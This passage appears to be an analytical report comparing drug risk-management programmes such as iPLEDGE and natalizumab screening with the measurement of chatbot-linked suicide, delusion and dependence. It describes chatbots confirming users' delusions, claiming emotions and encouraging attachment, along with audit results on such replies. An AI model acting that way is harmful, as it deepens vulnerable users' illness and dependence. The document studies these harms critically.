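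*Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues, 2012) reported 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients treated with natalizumab, or 2.1 per 1,000. Stored blood samples from before the diagnosis were available for 54 of the patients who developed PML, and all 54 samples contained the marker, antibodies to the JC virus. About 55 per cent of people with multiple sclerosis have these antibodies. If the antibodies had nothing to do with PML, the chance of finding them in all 54 samples would be 0.55<sup>54</sup>, or about one in 100 trillion.

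Two other factors also raised the risk: more than two years of treatment, and earlier treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system. Patients with all three factors developed PML at a rate of about 11 per 1,000, while the estimate for patients without antibodies was at most 0.09 per 1,000. Researchers later found that the amount of antibody, expressed as an index, divided patients more finely. Biogen now gives doctors these estimates of PML cases per 1,000 antibody-positive patients in each year of treatment:

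| Months of treatment | Index 0.9 or below | Index above 0.9, up to 1.5 | Index above 1.5 | Earlier immunosuppressants, any index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 13–24 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 25–36 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 37–48 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 49–60 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 61–72 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The index columns apply to patients who have never taken immunosuppressants. Their cumulative risk of PML over six years is about 29 per 1,000 with a high index and about 2 per 1,000 with a low one, so even in the high-index group about 97 per cent would finish six years without PML. A low index means that a patient almost certainly won't develop PML, though a high index is a poor predictor of who will. That is enough for a patient and a neurologist to decide whether to start the drug, continue it or switch to another.

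A negative result does not last indefinitely. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* puts the test's false-negative rate at 3 per cent and reports that 3 to 8 per cent of antibody-negative patients turn positive each year. At those rates, 11 to 28 per cent would turn positive within four years, so doctors need to repeat the test. The result also depends on which test is used. In *Risk assessment for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy using the two available tests*, Alba Suárez, Franco Rubio and colleagues ran two commercial antibody tests on the same samples from 80 patients. Of these patients, 34 per cent were positive on one test and 60 per cent on the other.

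It is less clear how many cases the marker has prevented. Werner and Huang (2016), in *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus*, noted that 96 per cent of PML cases in controlled studies had arisen in patients with an index above 0.9. They expected testing to cut the rate sharply, but found only a modest fall after nearly four years. Campagnolo, Dong and colleagues (2016), a group of Biogen employees, replied in *Statistical analysis of PML incidences of natalizumab-treated patients from 2009 to 2016*. They calculated that the rate had been rising steadily, and that the rise slowed by more than half from September 2013, about 18 months after the test arrived. They accepted that they could not say what caused the slowdown. Werner and Huang's measure divided all cases to date by all exposure to date, so it would have moved slowly even if new cases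 had dropped quickly.

The programme's records later suggested that longer gaps between doses might also lower the risk. Researchers compared antibody-positive patients who received the drug about every six weeks with those on the standard four-week schedule. The longer interval was associated with an 88 to 94 per cent lower risk of PML, depending on how they defined the groups. Doctors had chosen the schedules, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the records did not show whether the drug worked as well at the longer interval. The comparison required a register of patients and doses. The restrictions remain in force, and in July 2026 FDA adjusted the reporting timetable for a competing version of the drug to allow an accurate count of PML cases across all natalizumab products, according to FDA's *BLA 761322/S-008 Supplement Approval*.

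### Suicide, delusion and dependence

PML is a single disease that a scan and a laboratory test can confirm. The harms that people attribute to chatbots differ from it and from one another.

Suicide and self-harm are the easiest harms to define, because a death or an injury is a definite event, but their causes are the hardest to separate, since people harm themselves for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. A chatbot could contribute by encouraging a person, supplying a method or failing to direct them to help.

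Delusion and mania have a more specific proposed mechanism. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that a flattering, humanlike chatbot and its user can amplify each other's statements, because the user's messages shape the replies and the replies strengthen the user's belief. Most reported cases begin with ordinary use and develop gradually. The beliefs tend to concern a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, or a romance with the chatbot that the user believes is mutual. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis, and Au Yeung and colleagues warn that the name implies an unproven cause. Without an agreed case definition, two hospitals could report different totals for the same patients.

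Dependence is the hardest harm to define, because heavy use is not necessarily harmful. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. That definition depends on facts about someone's life that a conversation may not reveal.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for all three:

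| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Users per million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs. The groups also overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares come to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Researchers writing in August and October 2026 still relied on them.

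A weekly share also leaves the yearly total uncertain. The yearly share could range from 0.15 per cent, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 7.8 per cent, if different people did so each week. A safety programme for a small, stable group would differ greatly from one for a large, changing group.

### Why a sign does not establish a cause

OpenAI's figures count people who show signs of distress, whatever the reason. They include people who were suicidal before opening ChatGPT, people whose despair deepened during a long exchange, and people whom the chatbot persuaded to call a friend. To estimate the harm the chatbot causes, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time. Emotional reliance is a partial exception, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but researchers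 would still need further evidence to show that the attachment has damaged the person's life.

Counts can also miss users who never tell the chatbot about their suicide plans, or whose delusions could be mistaken for the plot of a novel.

Hospital records come closer to showing harm, because a clinician has examined the patient. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, Healthcare in Europe reports. Chatbot use seemed to have had harmful effects on the illness of 38 of them, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Østergaard told NR Times, in *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, that the number of cases had risen partly because staff had become more aware of the technology. He also said that many other cases had probably gone undetected.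 Doctors can record a link only if they ask about chatbot use or the patient mentions it.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, made a similar search at an American medical centre. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 (0.013 per cent) whose chatbot use had worsened a psychotic disorder. For comparison, they identified 17 patients with psychosis who used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes, and 28 with delusions involving AI but no chatbot use in their notes.

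Seventeen of the 28 affected patients (61 per cent) were seen for a first episode of psychosis, compared with 18 per cent of the neutral users. Earlier hospital stays, psychiatric medication and suicide attempts did not clearly distinguish the groups. With so few patients, the study could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that psychiatric history may be a poor marker of risk. A service that excluded people with a known psychotic illness would have missed most of these patients, because they had no such diagnosis before this episode.

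Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. That fits the proposed mechanism, though the raters relied on doctors' notes rather than the conversations. Most cases occurred after GPT-4o's release, but chatbot use was also growing, so the timing does not establish that the model caused them.

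The researchers describe their 0.013 per cent as converging with OpenAI's estimates, but the figures measure different things, so any agreement between them would be a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs in one week, whatever the cause. The hospital study covered more than three years and counted only diagnosed patients whose notes linked worsening symptoms to a chatbot.

Several causes can act together in a single case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had also contributed to his mania, so removing the chatbot might have shortened the episode or changed nothing. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* draws on the chat logs of 19 people who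 reported psychological harm. Most of those who had spiralled into delusion believed the chatbot was sentient and had formed a strong bond with it. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell how often the same belief and bond are harmless.

Dependence has been studied more than psychosis, but the research offers less evidence of serious harm. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 relevant articles, of which 36 concerned dependence and only seven psychosis. Problematic use was correlated with more mental health symptoms, but may not have caused them. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about AI harms and chatbot addiction. Users described compulsive use, relapse and attempts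 to stop, which suggests that some experience their chatbot use much like an addiction. Like the GPT-4o protest posts, these come from a self-selected group and can't show how common the problem is.

### Testing chatbots on simulated patients

Researchers can simulate a person with psychosis to test a chatbot, because it would be unethical to assign a real patient to one that might make the illness worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit called SIM-VAIL, in which one AI model plays a vulnerable user, a second is the chatbot under test and a third scores the replies.

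The simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a false belief, getting help with a risky action or finding a chatbot to depend on. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if the chatbot failed seriously. The scoring model rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful) on overall concern, and also rated specific risks such as encouraging dependence.

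Chatbot behaviour was most concerning with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and concern also rose fastest over those conversations. Scores were much lower for simulated users with no mental health problem, even when they had the same aims. Because the researchers assigned the vulnerabilities, this is good evidence that the same chatbot behaves worse with some kinds of user than with others. The results also suggest that a diagnosis alone would be a crude marker of risk, since simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew little concerning behaviour overall, but more when they sought dependence or help with something risky.

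Scores also varied by chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0, GPT-5 averaged about 3.0, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. A Claude model had played both the user and the judge, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

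Twenty-seven clinicians also rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The AI judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but the clinicians agreed only moderately on what counted as concerning. Because the simulated users were designed to provoke failures, the audit cannot show how often such exchanges happen in real life. It also cannot show that a real person would have become more ill. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting into crisis over days or weeks, much longer than ten exchanges would take.

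### The arithmetic of searching for rare distress

Suppose a company decides to look for users in danger by testing everyone's conversations. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, also depends on how common the condition is:

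positive predictive value = *p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)],

where *p* is the share of users with the condition. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, treats OpenAI's estimates as the true shares, and applies the test to 1,000,000 weekly users.

| | Suicidal planning (0.15%) | Psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
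| Users with the condition | 1,500 | 700 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 630 |
| Missed | 150 | 70 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,993 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.9% | 5.9% |

A test that is right about 99 per cent of the people who are not in danger is still wrong about most of the people it flags, because so few users are in danger. Greater sensitivity hardly helps, since even a test that missed nobody would be right about only 13.1 per cent of the people it flagged for suicidal planning. Greater specificity helps far more, but for half of the flags to be right, it would have to reach about 99.86 per cent for suicidal planning and 99.94 per cent for psychosis or mania.

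The same arithmetic affects prevalence estimates. In this example the test flags 1.13 per cent of users as planning suicide, more than seven times the true share. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease and explains that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations. It did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its detection system with the estimates.

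Repeated testing adds to the errors. If errors were random, a user who was not at risk would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one false flag over 52 weekly tests. In practice, the same people would probably be wrongly flagged repeatedly, such as crime novelists, nurses and psychology students.

Testing the flagged users again could remove most false flags. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 92 per cent of users flagged twice would be planning suicide. The two tests together would miss 285 of the 1,500 users planning suicide. But two systems reading the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes, so a useful second test needs new information, such as the person's answer to a direct question.

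About 55 per cent of natalizumab patients have the antibodies that the drug's screening test detects. With a 3 per cent false-negative rate and an assumed specificity of 99 per cent, more than 99 per cent of positive results would be correct. Yet the overall rate of PML implies that only about four in 1,000 antibody-positive patients had developed it by 2012. Doctors can tolerate that low figure because a positive result leads to a conversation, closer monitoring or a different drug. Similarly, false flags on a chatbot would matter little if they led only to a helpline number, but a great deal if they led to a call to the police.

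A pregnancy test, which detects a hormone, is also easier to check, because a scan or the passage of time soon shows whether the result was right. A distress detector's accuracy is hard to measure, and harder still to improve, because no later event shows whether a person was planning suicide on a particular evening. Someone who makes no attempt may have been in no danger, or may have changed their mind, perhaps because of help they received after being flagged.

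### Scoring the chatbot's replies instead

A company can avoid part of this problem by looking for dangerous behaviour in its own product. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), by a Microsoft team, proposes this approach. It covers eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm and that a reader can recognise in a single reply. In four of them, the chatbot presents itself as human by claiming consciousness, emotions, a body or a life history. The others are encouraging attachment, offering itself as a replacement for people, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping to invade someone's privacy. None concerns suicide methods or encouragement to self-harm, so the list is better suited to delusion and dependence.

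The team generated 47,062 replies from several AI models, used other models to label them, and checked a sample of the labels against one person's judgement. Their best detector picks out suspicious replies with a low-compute filter, then classifies them with a larger model. On the human-labelled test set, 86 per cent of its detections were correct and it found 76 per cent of the real instances, averaged across the eight behaviours. These behaviours were more common in the test set than in ordinary conversation, so the share of correct detections would probably fall in everyday use, for the same reason as in the screening calculation.

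Akpinar and colleagues say that a single detection is not evidence of harm. Dozens of affectionate remarks over a month may be harmful even if one is not. When they ran the detector on conversations from earlier research on delusions, the behaviours clustered in neighbouring replies, so tracking them over time may be more informative than reacting to each one.

A false detection also does the user less harm here. If the system wrongly decides that a reply encouraged attachment, the company may correct something harmless, but it has not labelled anyone as mentally ill. If the detection is correct, the company can change the model for everyone. OpenAI already measures its models partly in this way, and estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Its clinical experts agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply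 was desirable, so the target is still imprecise.

Some replies are dangerous only to particular people. Advice to fast may do no harm to a healthy adult but serious harm to someone with an eating disorder. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge scored each conversation on its own, then again with the health information that the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated safe on their own were rated unsafe for that user when the judge had this information. To catch these cases when it scores replies, a company must keep and use a record of what each user has disclosed about their health.

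## Restricted distribution of drugs that cause birth defects

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, is nearly ideal for restricted distribution. Its gravest harm is well defined, nobody disputes the cause, and a cheap test identifies the patients who must not take it. Brzeziński, Feszak and colleagues (2025), in *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, cite estimates that 20 to 35 per cent of fetuses exposed to the drug develop major birth defects. Another 30 to 60 per cent may have developmental problems without visible defects. At standard doses, the drug also clears acne completely in 85 to 90 per cent of patients. Chatbots offer none of these advantages, so the results with isotretinoin are probably about the best that a programme of this kind can achieve.

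The American programme, iPLEDGE, is the largest REMS. More than 300,000 new patients join each year, and over 20,000 prescribers and 50,000 pharmacies take part.

### From stickers to a closed loop

FDA approved isotretinoin in 1982 and at first relied on the label and letters to doctors. In 1988 the manufacturer added patient education, consent forms and reminders. Even so, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), data presented in 2000 showed that 36 per cent of women of childbearing age had not had a pregnancy test before treatment. FDA's advisers recommended tying each prescription to a pregnancy test.

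Under the next programme, SMART, doctors were meant to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to tell the pharmacist that counselling and testing had taken place. Well over 90 per cent of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9 per cent of the women who received one said they had not had a pregnancy test. Pharmacists had no way to check whether the test had been done. iPLEDGE, which fully replaced SMART on 1 March 2006, had pharmacists consult a central database instead.

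### One patient's path through iPLEDGE

Suppose a 22-year-old woman asks for isotretinoin under the rules FDA described in 2023. Most of those rules still apply, and nearly all the evidence on iPLEDGE comes from patients who followed them or similar ones.

Her doctor must be certified, which means reading a guide, signing an undertaking and renewing it every year. The doctor enrols her, records that she could become pregnant, explains the danger and has her sign a form. Men enrol too, because pharmacists can't reliably tell from a name or appearance who could become pregnant. She takes a first pregnancy test, which detects any pregnancy that is far enough along.

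She then waits 30 days, during which she must use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex. The wait gives the contraception time to take effect and allows time for a very recent pregnancy that the first test may have missed to become detectable. A certified laboratory then carries out a second test. If her periods are regular, the test is done in the first five days of her menstrual cycle, when she is least likely to be pregnant.

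The doctor enters the patient's negative pregnancy test, confirms that she has been counselled and records her methods of contraception. The patient logs in separately and enters her methods herself. If the two entries for her main method differ, the system blocks authorisation until they correct the mismatch, which may be a sign that she has changed methods or misunderstood the plan. She must also answer questions about contraception and birth defects every month, so a patient who has forgotten or never understood the danger has to review it before getting more of the drug.

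The pharmacist requests an authorisation number, which the system issues only if the doctor is certified, the patient is enrolled and all the month's entries are complete. The pharmacist may not hand over the drug without the number, so the earlier steps are binding. The patient has seven days from giving her pregnancy test sample to collect the drug. This deadline limits how old the result can be, since the test can't rule out a pregnancy that begins afterwards.

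A patient who could become pregnant receives at most 30 days' supply, with no refills. To get more, she needs another negative pregnancy test and another authorisation. A course usually lasts 15 to 20 weeks, so she goes through this four or five times. She takes another test at the end of treatment and one 30 days later, because the drug remains dangerous to a fetus for a month after the last dose. The 30-day limit also reduces the number of leftover capsules. In each reporting period from March 2017 to December 2021, FDA counted between one and eight pregnancies in patients who had taken leftovers.

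Pharmacists nearly always comply with the system. In the same five reporting periods, they dispensed only 0.6 to 2 in every 10,000 authorised prescriptions without the number. iPLEDGE is clearly better than the sticker at making sure that doctors and patients complete the required steps.

### The evidence on pregnancies

The best direct comparison could not confirm the expectation that completing more steps would reduce the number of exposed pregnancies. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, studied 9,912 courses of treatment among 8,344 women who could become pregnant and who filled at least one isotretinoin prescription at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health care provider, between March 2004 and February 2008. The researchers reviewed medical charts and confirmed 29 fetal exposures, at rates of 3.11 per 1,000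 courses under SMART and 2.67 under iPLEDGE.

The estimated risk under iPLEDGE was 0.76 times the earlier risk. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.61, so the data are consistent with anything from a 64 per cent fall to a 61 per cent rise. If iPLEDGE had made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 69 per cent of the time (P = 0.69).

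The two rates imply about 18 exposed pregnancies before the change from SMART to iPLEDGE and 11 after it. At the old rate, the later courses of treatment would have led to about 13. A difference of two pregnancies is far too small to establish a useful effect or rule one out, so *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* wrongly describes the fall as significant. The study also cannot show how iPLEDGE compares with having no programme, because SMART already called for pregnancy tests.

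Other sources give very different pictures:

| Source | Pregnancies counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, SMART, 2004–06 | Exposures confirmed in medical charts | 3.11 per 1,000 courses |
| Shin and colleagues, iPLEDGE, 2006–08 | Exposures confirmed in medical charts | 2.67 per 1,000 courses |
| Reports to FDA, 1997–2017 | Any reported pregnancy during treatment | 6,740 in total, with no rate |
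| Manufacturers, 2017–21 | Pregnancies reported to the iPLEDGE registry | 0.6 to 0.9 per 1,000 eligible patients |

The manufacturers' rate is about a third of the rate at Kaiser, and part of the difference probably comes from how each group found pregnancies. Shin and colleagues examined patients' charts, while the manufacturers rely on positive tests entered in the system and on reports from doctors, patients and others. A woman who becomes pregnant, stops taking the drug and never returns to her dermatologist may not appear in the manufacturers' figures.

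The denominators also differ. Shin and colleagues divided by courses of treatment, while the manufacturers divide by patients who could become pregnant and received at least one authorisation in the reporting period, so a patient whose course spans two periods can count in both. The real rate may also have fallen since 2008 as more women used long-acting contraception. Brzeziński and colleagues quote other figures for iPLEDGE, 0.65 per cent in its first year and 0.3 to 0.5 per cent in later years, several times the manufacturers' recent rate.

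Reports to FDA cannot show how iPLEDGE affected the number of pregnancies among women taking isotretinoin. MDedge's *iPledge* describes an analysis by Elizabeth Tkachenko and colleagues, who found seven reported pregnancies in 1997, a peak of 768 in 2006 and between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 to 2017. Almost 70 per cent of the reports came after iPLEDGE began, but manufacturers started a central pregnancy registry in 2006, so better reporting probably explains much of the peak. The later decline does not show that iPLEDGE worked, because the researchers did not know how many women took the drug each year. Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening* also lists a national fall in teenage pregnancy and wider use of emergency contraception as possible causes of the decline.

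### Pregnancies caught before treatment

The most direct evidence of benefit is the number of pregnancies that the second test caught. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), submitted by the isotretinoin manufacturers' group, reports at least 516 over the programme's first 16 reporting years. These women first tested negative, then tested positive after the 30-day wait, before any pharmacy supplied the drug. The true number may be higher, since doctors did not have to report such cases until December 2021.

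The wait and the second test evidently catch pregnancies that a single test misses. It is less clear how many of the 516 would have been exposed without iPLEDGE. SMART also called for two tests, and many of these women would have taken the second one without a central database. The closed loop prevented exposure only for those who would otherwise have skipped the second test.

Canada provides a rough comparison because its programme also calls for two negative tests, along with written consent and two reliable forms of contraception, but no system checks compliance before a pharmacy dispenses the drug. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a study of 59,271 Canadian women who had 102,308 courses. Between 186 and 367 became pregnant during treatment, depending on the definition of pregnancy. This is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses, a range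 that includes both of Kaiser's rates. The countries, years and methods differ, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that restricted distribution has a large advantage.

The same Canadian study shows how easily the rate can change. The researchers counted 1,473 pregnancies during up to 42 weeks of follow-up, or 24.9 per 1,000 users. IPMG cites the study for a rate of 16 to 24 per 1,000 women during treatment, which makes Canada look much worse than the other summary's 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 users.

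European results vary just as widely. The European programme also calls for contraception, pregnancy tests and a 30-day limit on supply, but doctors apply it unevenly. Brzeziński and colleagues cite an Estonian study that found 17 pregnancies during or shortly after treatment among 2,575 women, or 6.6 per 1,000. About 65 per cent of the women had no record of effective contraception. In their own study of 569 Polish patients, nobody became pregnant, including those who were not required to take monthly tests. Even at Kaiser's later rate, a group of that size would have more than a one-in-five chance of having no pregnancies, so the result offers only limited reassurance.

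### Why the general population is a poor comparison

The manufacturers also compare their rate of under 1 per 1,000 with 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 women and girls aged 15 to 44 in the United States in 2011. They acknowledge that "direct comparisons are not possible" but present the gap as evidence that iPLEDGE is working.

Much of the gap has other explanations. The national figure covers a full year, but a usual course of treatment lasts 15 to 20 weeks. At the national rate, about 13 to 17 pregnancies per 1,000 would occur in that time. The national estimate also combines birth statistics with surveys about pregnancy and abortion, while the manufacturers count only the pregnancies they learn about.

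Women taking isotretinoin also differ from the general population. They begin treatment after two negative pregnancy tests, know that a pregnancy could be disastrous and have agreed to avoid one. Abstinence is their most common choice of contraception. At Kaiser, the rate was only 3.11 per 1,000 courses before iPLEDGE, so most of the difference from the general population already existed under the older programme. A fair comparison would need similar patients taking the same drug under different rules. Shin and colleagues attempted this but had too few cases.

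### What the checks cannot reach

FDA's advisers had set two aims for isotretinoin: no woman should start the drug while pregnant, and none should become pregnant while taking it. A pregnancy test serves the first aim well but can't prevent conception. In the five periods to December 2021, 62 to 72 per cent of the patients who became pregnant under iPLEDGE conceived while taking the drug. For them, the monthly test could only shorten the exposure, which lasted a median of 16 to 17 days.

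Preventing those pregnancies depends on what patients do at home, which the system monitors only through their own answers. Doctors most often reported that the patient had not used two forms of contraception or that contraception had failed. The comprehension questions do not identify these patients. In the period ending in December 2021, over 96 per cent of those who became pregnant had passed the monthly test at the first attempt, compared with over 95 per cent of the others. Ignorance of the danger was evidently not the main problem, so more questions about it would be unlikely to help.

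More reliable contraception might prevent more pregnancies. Intrauterine devices and implants have typical failure rates below 1 per cent and don't rely on the patient remembering to use them. FDA says doctors should ideally recommend such a method with any drug that can cause birth defects. iPLEDGE does not require one, and the pill and condoms were the most common combination among patients who became pregnant.

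The pregnancy registry is meant to help explain what went wrong, but participation is voluntary. In the period ending in December 2021, it had no information about causes for 95 of 184 pregnancies. FDA judged that iPLEDGE had met its goal of preventing fetal exposure in all five periods, although at least 182 pregnancies were reported in each. It based this judgment partly on compliance with the required steps and on a stable number of pregnancies. Neither measure shows how many pregnancies would have occurred under a less restrictive programme. In 2011 the chair of an FDA advisory meeting suggested that the programme had perhaps "maximized our ability to control people" and that some failures would happen unless FDA banned the drug.

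### Lost and interrupted treatment

Isotretinoin prescriptions for women fell after iPLEDGE began. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* cites an analysis that found this fall among females aged 13 to 45 between 2004 and 2008. The analysis found that contraceptive use alongside isotretinoin rose slightly at first, but the rise did not last. The Kaiser rates also imply a fall in isotretinoin courses, from about 5,790 in the two years before iPLEDGE to 4,120 in the two years after.

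As with alosetron, treating fewer people reduces the number of injuries without making treatment safer. The figures also don't show how many of the women who went without the drug had severe acne. The decline did not last. The FDA estimates that prescriptions to female patients doubled from about 504,000 in 2013 to just over a million in 2022.

Patients who persisted often faced delays. At first, men and women who missed the seven-day window had to wait another 23 days. The FDA had the manufacturers drop this rule for men in October 2006 and largely drop it for women a year later. A woman who missed the window for her first prescription still had to wait at least 19 days from her last pregnancy test before taking another, so that she would not start the drug during her most fertile days. This happened to about 15 to 20 per cent of patients who could become pregnant.

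The manufacturers wanted to keep the 19-day wait because it had revealed 12 pregnancies in five reporting periods, three of them in the last. Roughly 150,000 patients who could become pregnant joined the programme in that last period. If 15 to 20 per cent of them had to wait, about 8,000 to 10,000 patients waited for each pregnancy detected. An immediate repeat test might have found some of the three. Whether the wait was justified depends on how one weighs a few weeks of untreated acne against a severe birth defect, but few of the programme's rules had such a low yield.

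The system also refused authorisation very often, recording between about 970,000 and 2.3 million refusals in each of the five periods for women who could become pregnant, and between 330,000 and 910,000 for men. One prescription can be refused several times and still be authorised once someone completes the missing entry, so these figures don't show how many patients were denied treatment. Many of the refusals had little to do with safety. Among patients who could not become pregnant, 72 to 78 per cent of refusals in the year to February 2023 were because the doctor had not recorded that month's counselling.

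### The system failure of December 2021

In December 2021, a change to the programme's database kept many patients from getting the drug. The company that ran the database had decided to leave, so the manufacturers moved everyone's records to a new contractor's system, which went live on 13 December. The encrypted passwords could not be moved with the records. Many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and the call centre could not handle all the requests for help.

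A closed loop is particularly vulnerable to this kind of failure because every sale requires an authorisation number. If the doctor or the patient is locked out, the pharmacist can't get that number or complete the sale, even if the pharmacist is certified, the capsules are in stock and the patient has a negative pregnancy test. About half of the patients could not become pregnant, but they lost access as well.

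According to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the agency proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers said they could not put them in place quickly. A month after the launch, most users could log in again, but FDA said much work remained. The agency had required the programme but did not run the software, and it had no backup that would have let pharmacists supply patients safely in the meantime. Anyone designing a closed loop needs to decide beforehand what happens when it fails, because suspending the checks would expose some pregnancies to the drug, while keeping them interrupts treatment for everyone who can't get through them.

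### What changed in November 2026

The failure led FDA to review the whole programme, and in March 2023 it asked its advisers about possible changes. MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting* reports that most of them voted to change the 19-day wait and the monthly record of counselling for patients who could not become pregnant. FDA's reviewers had opposed home pregnancy tests because some patients had falsified results, but FDA decided to allow them. Citeline's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA* describes this as one of several ways in which FDA went further than it had first seemed willing to go.

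FDA had temporarily allowed home pregnancy tests in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the number of reported pregnancies stayed stable. This is mildly reassuring, but FDA did not know how many patients had tested at home, or whether patients who became pregnant were more likely to have done so than those who did not.

The new rules took effect on 15 November 2026:

- If the doctor agrees, patients can test at home during and after treatment. Tests before the first dose must still take place in a medical setting, and doctors who allow home tests must have procedures to reduce misreading and falsification.
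- A patient who misses the seven-day window can take another test immediately. The 19-day wait no longer applies.
- Doctors record counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant only at enrolment, instead of every month.
- Patients who cannot become pregnant no longer have a 30-day limit for collecting each prescription.

FDA had also told the manufacturers to stop using the registry to track how pregnancies ended and whether the babies were healthy. At least a third of the pregnancies had been lost to follow-up, and doctors already knew what the drug could do to a fetus.

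The central check remains in place. NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), a notice from the American community pharmacists' association, confirms that each supply still needs a new prescription and authorisation and is limited to 30 days. The changes remove steps that caught few pregnancies or applied to people who could not become pregnant. Home testing is the riskiest change, because the system will again depend on a test that nobody at a clinic or laboratory has witnessed, much as SMART depended on the sticker.

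More than three and a half years passed between the advisers' vote and the new rules. FDA ordered the changes in November 2023 and approved the manufacturers' revised programme in February 2026. The rules were due to start on 8 August, but FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026) explains that the system needed more testing to avoid technical problems and interrupted treatment, both of which had occurred in December 2021.

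### Thalidomide and its relatives

Thalidomide was first sold for morning sickness, among other uses, and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. In 1998 FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that prescribers, pharmacies and patients all registered. FDA imposed these requirements from the start of the new approval, whereas it tried weaker measures with isotretinoin for more than 20 years. Doctors now use thalidomide mainly for multiple myeloma, and two related drugs, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, have similar programmes.

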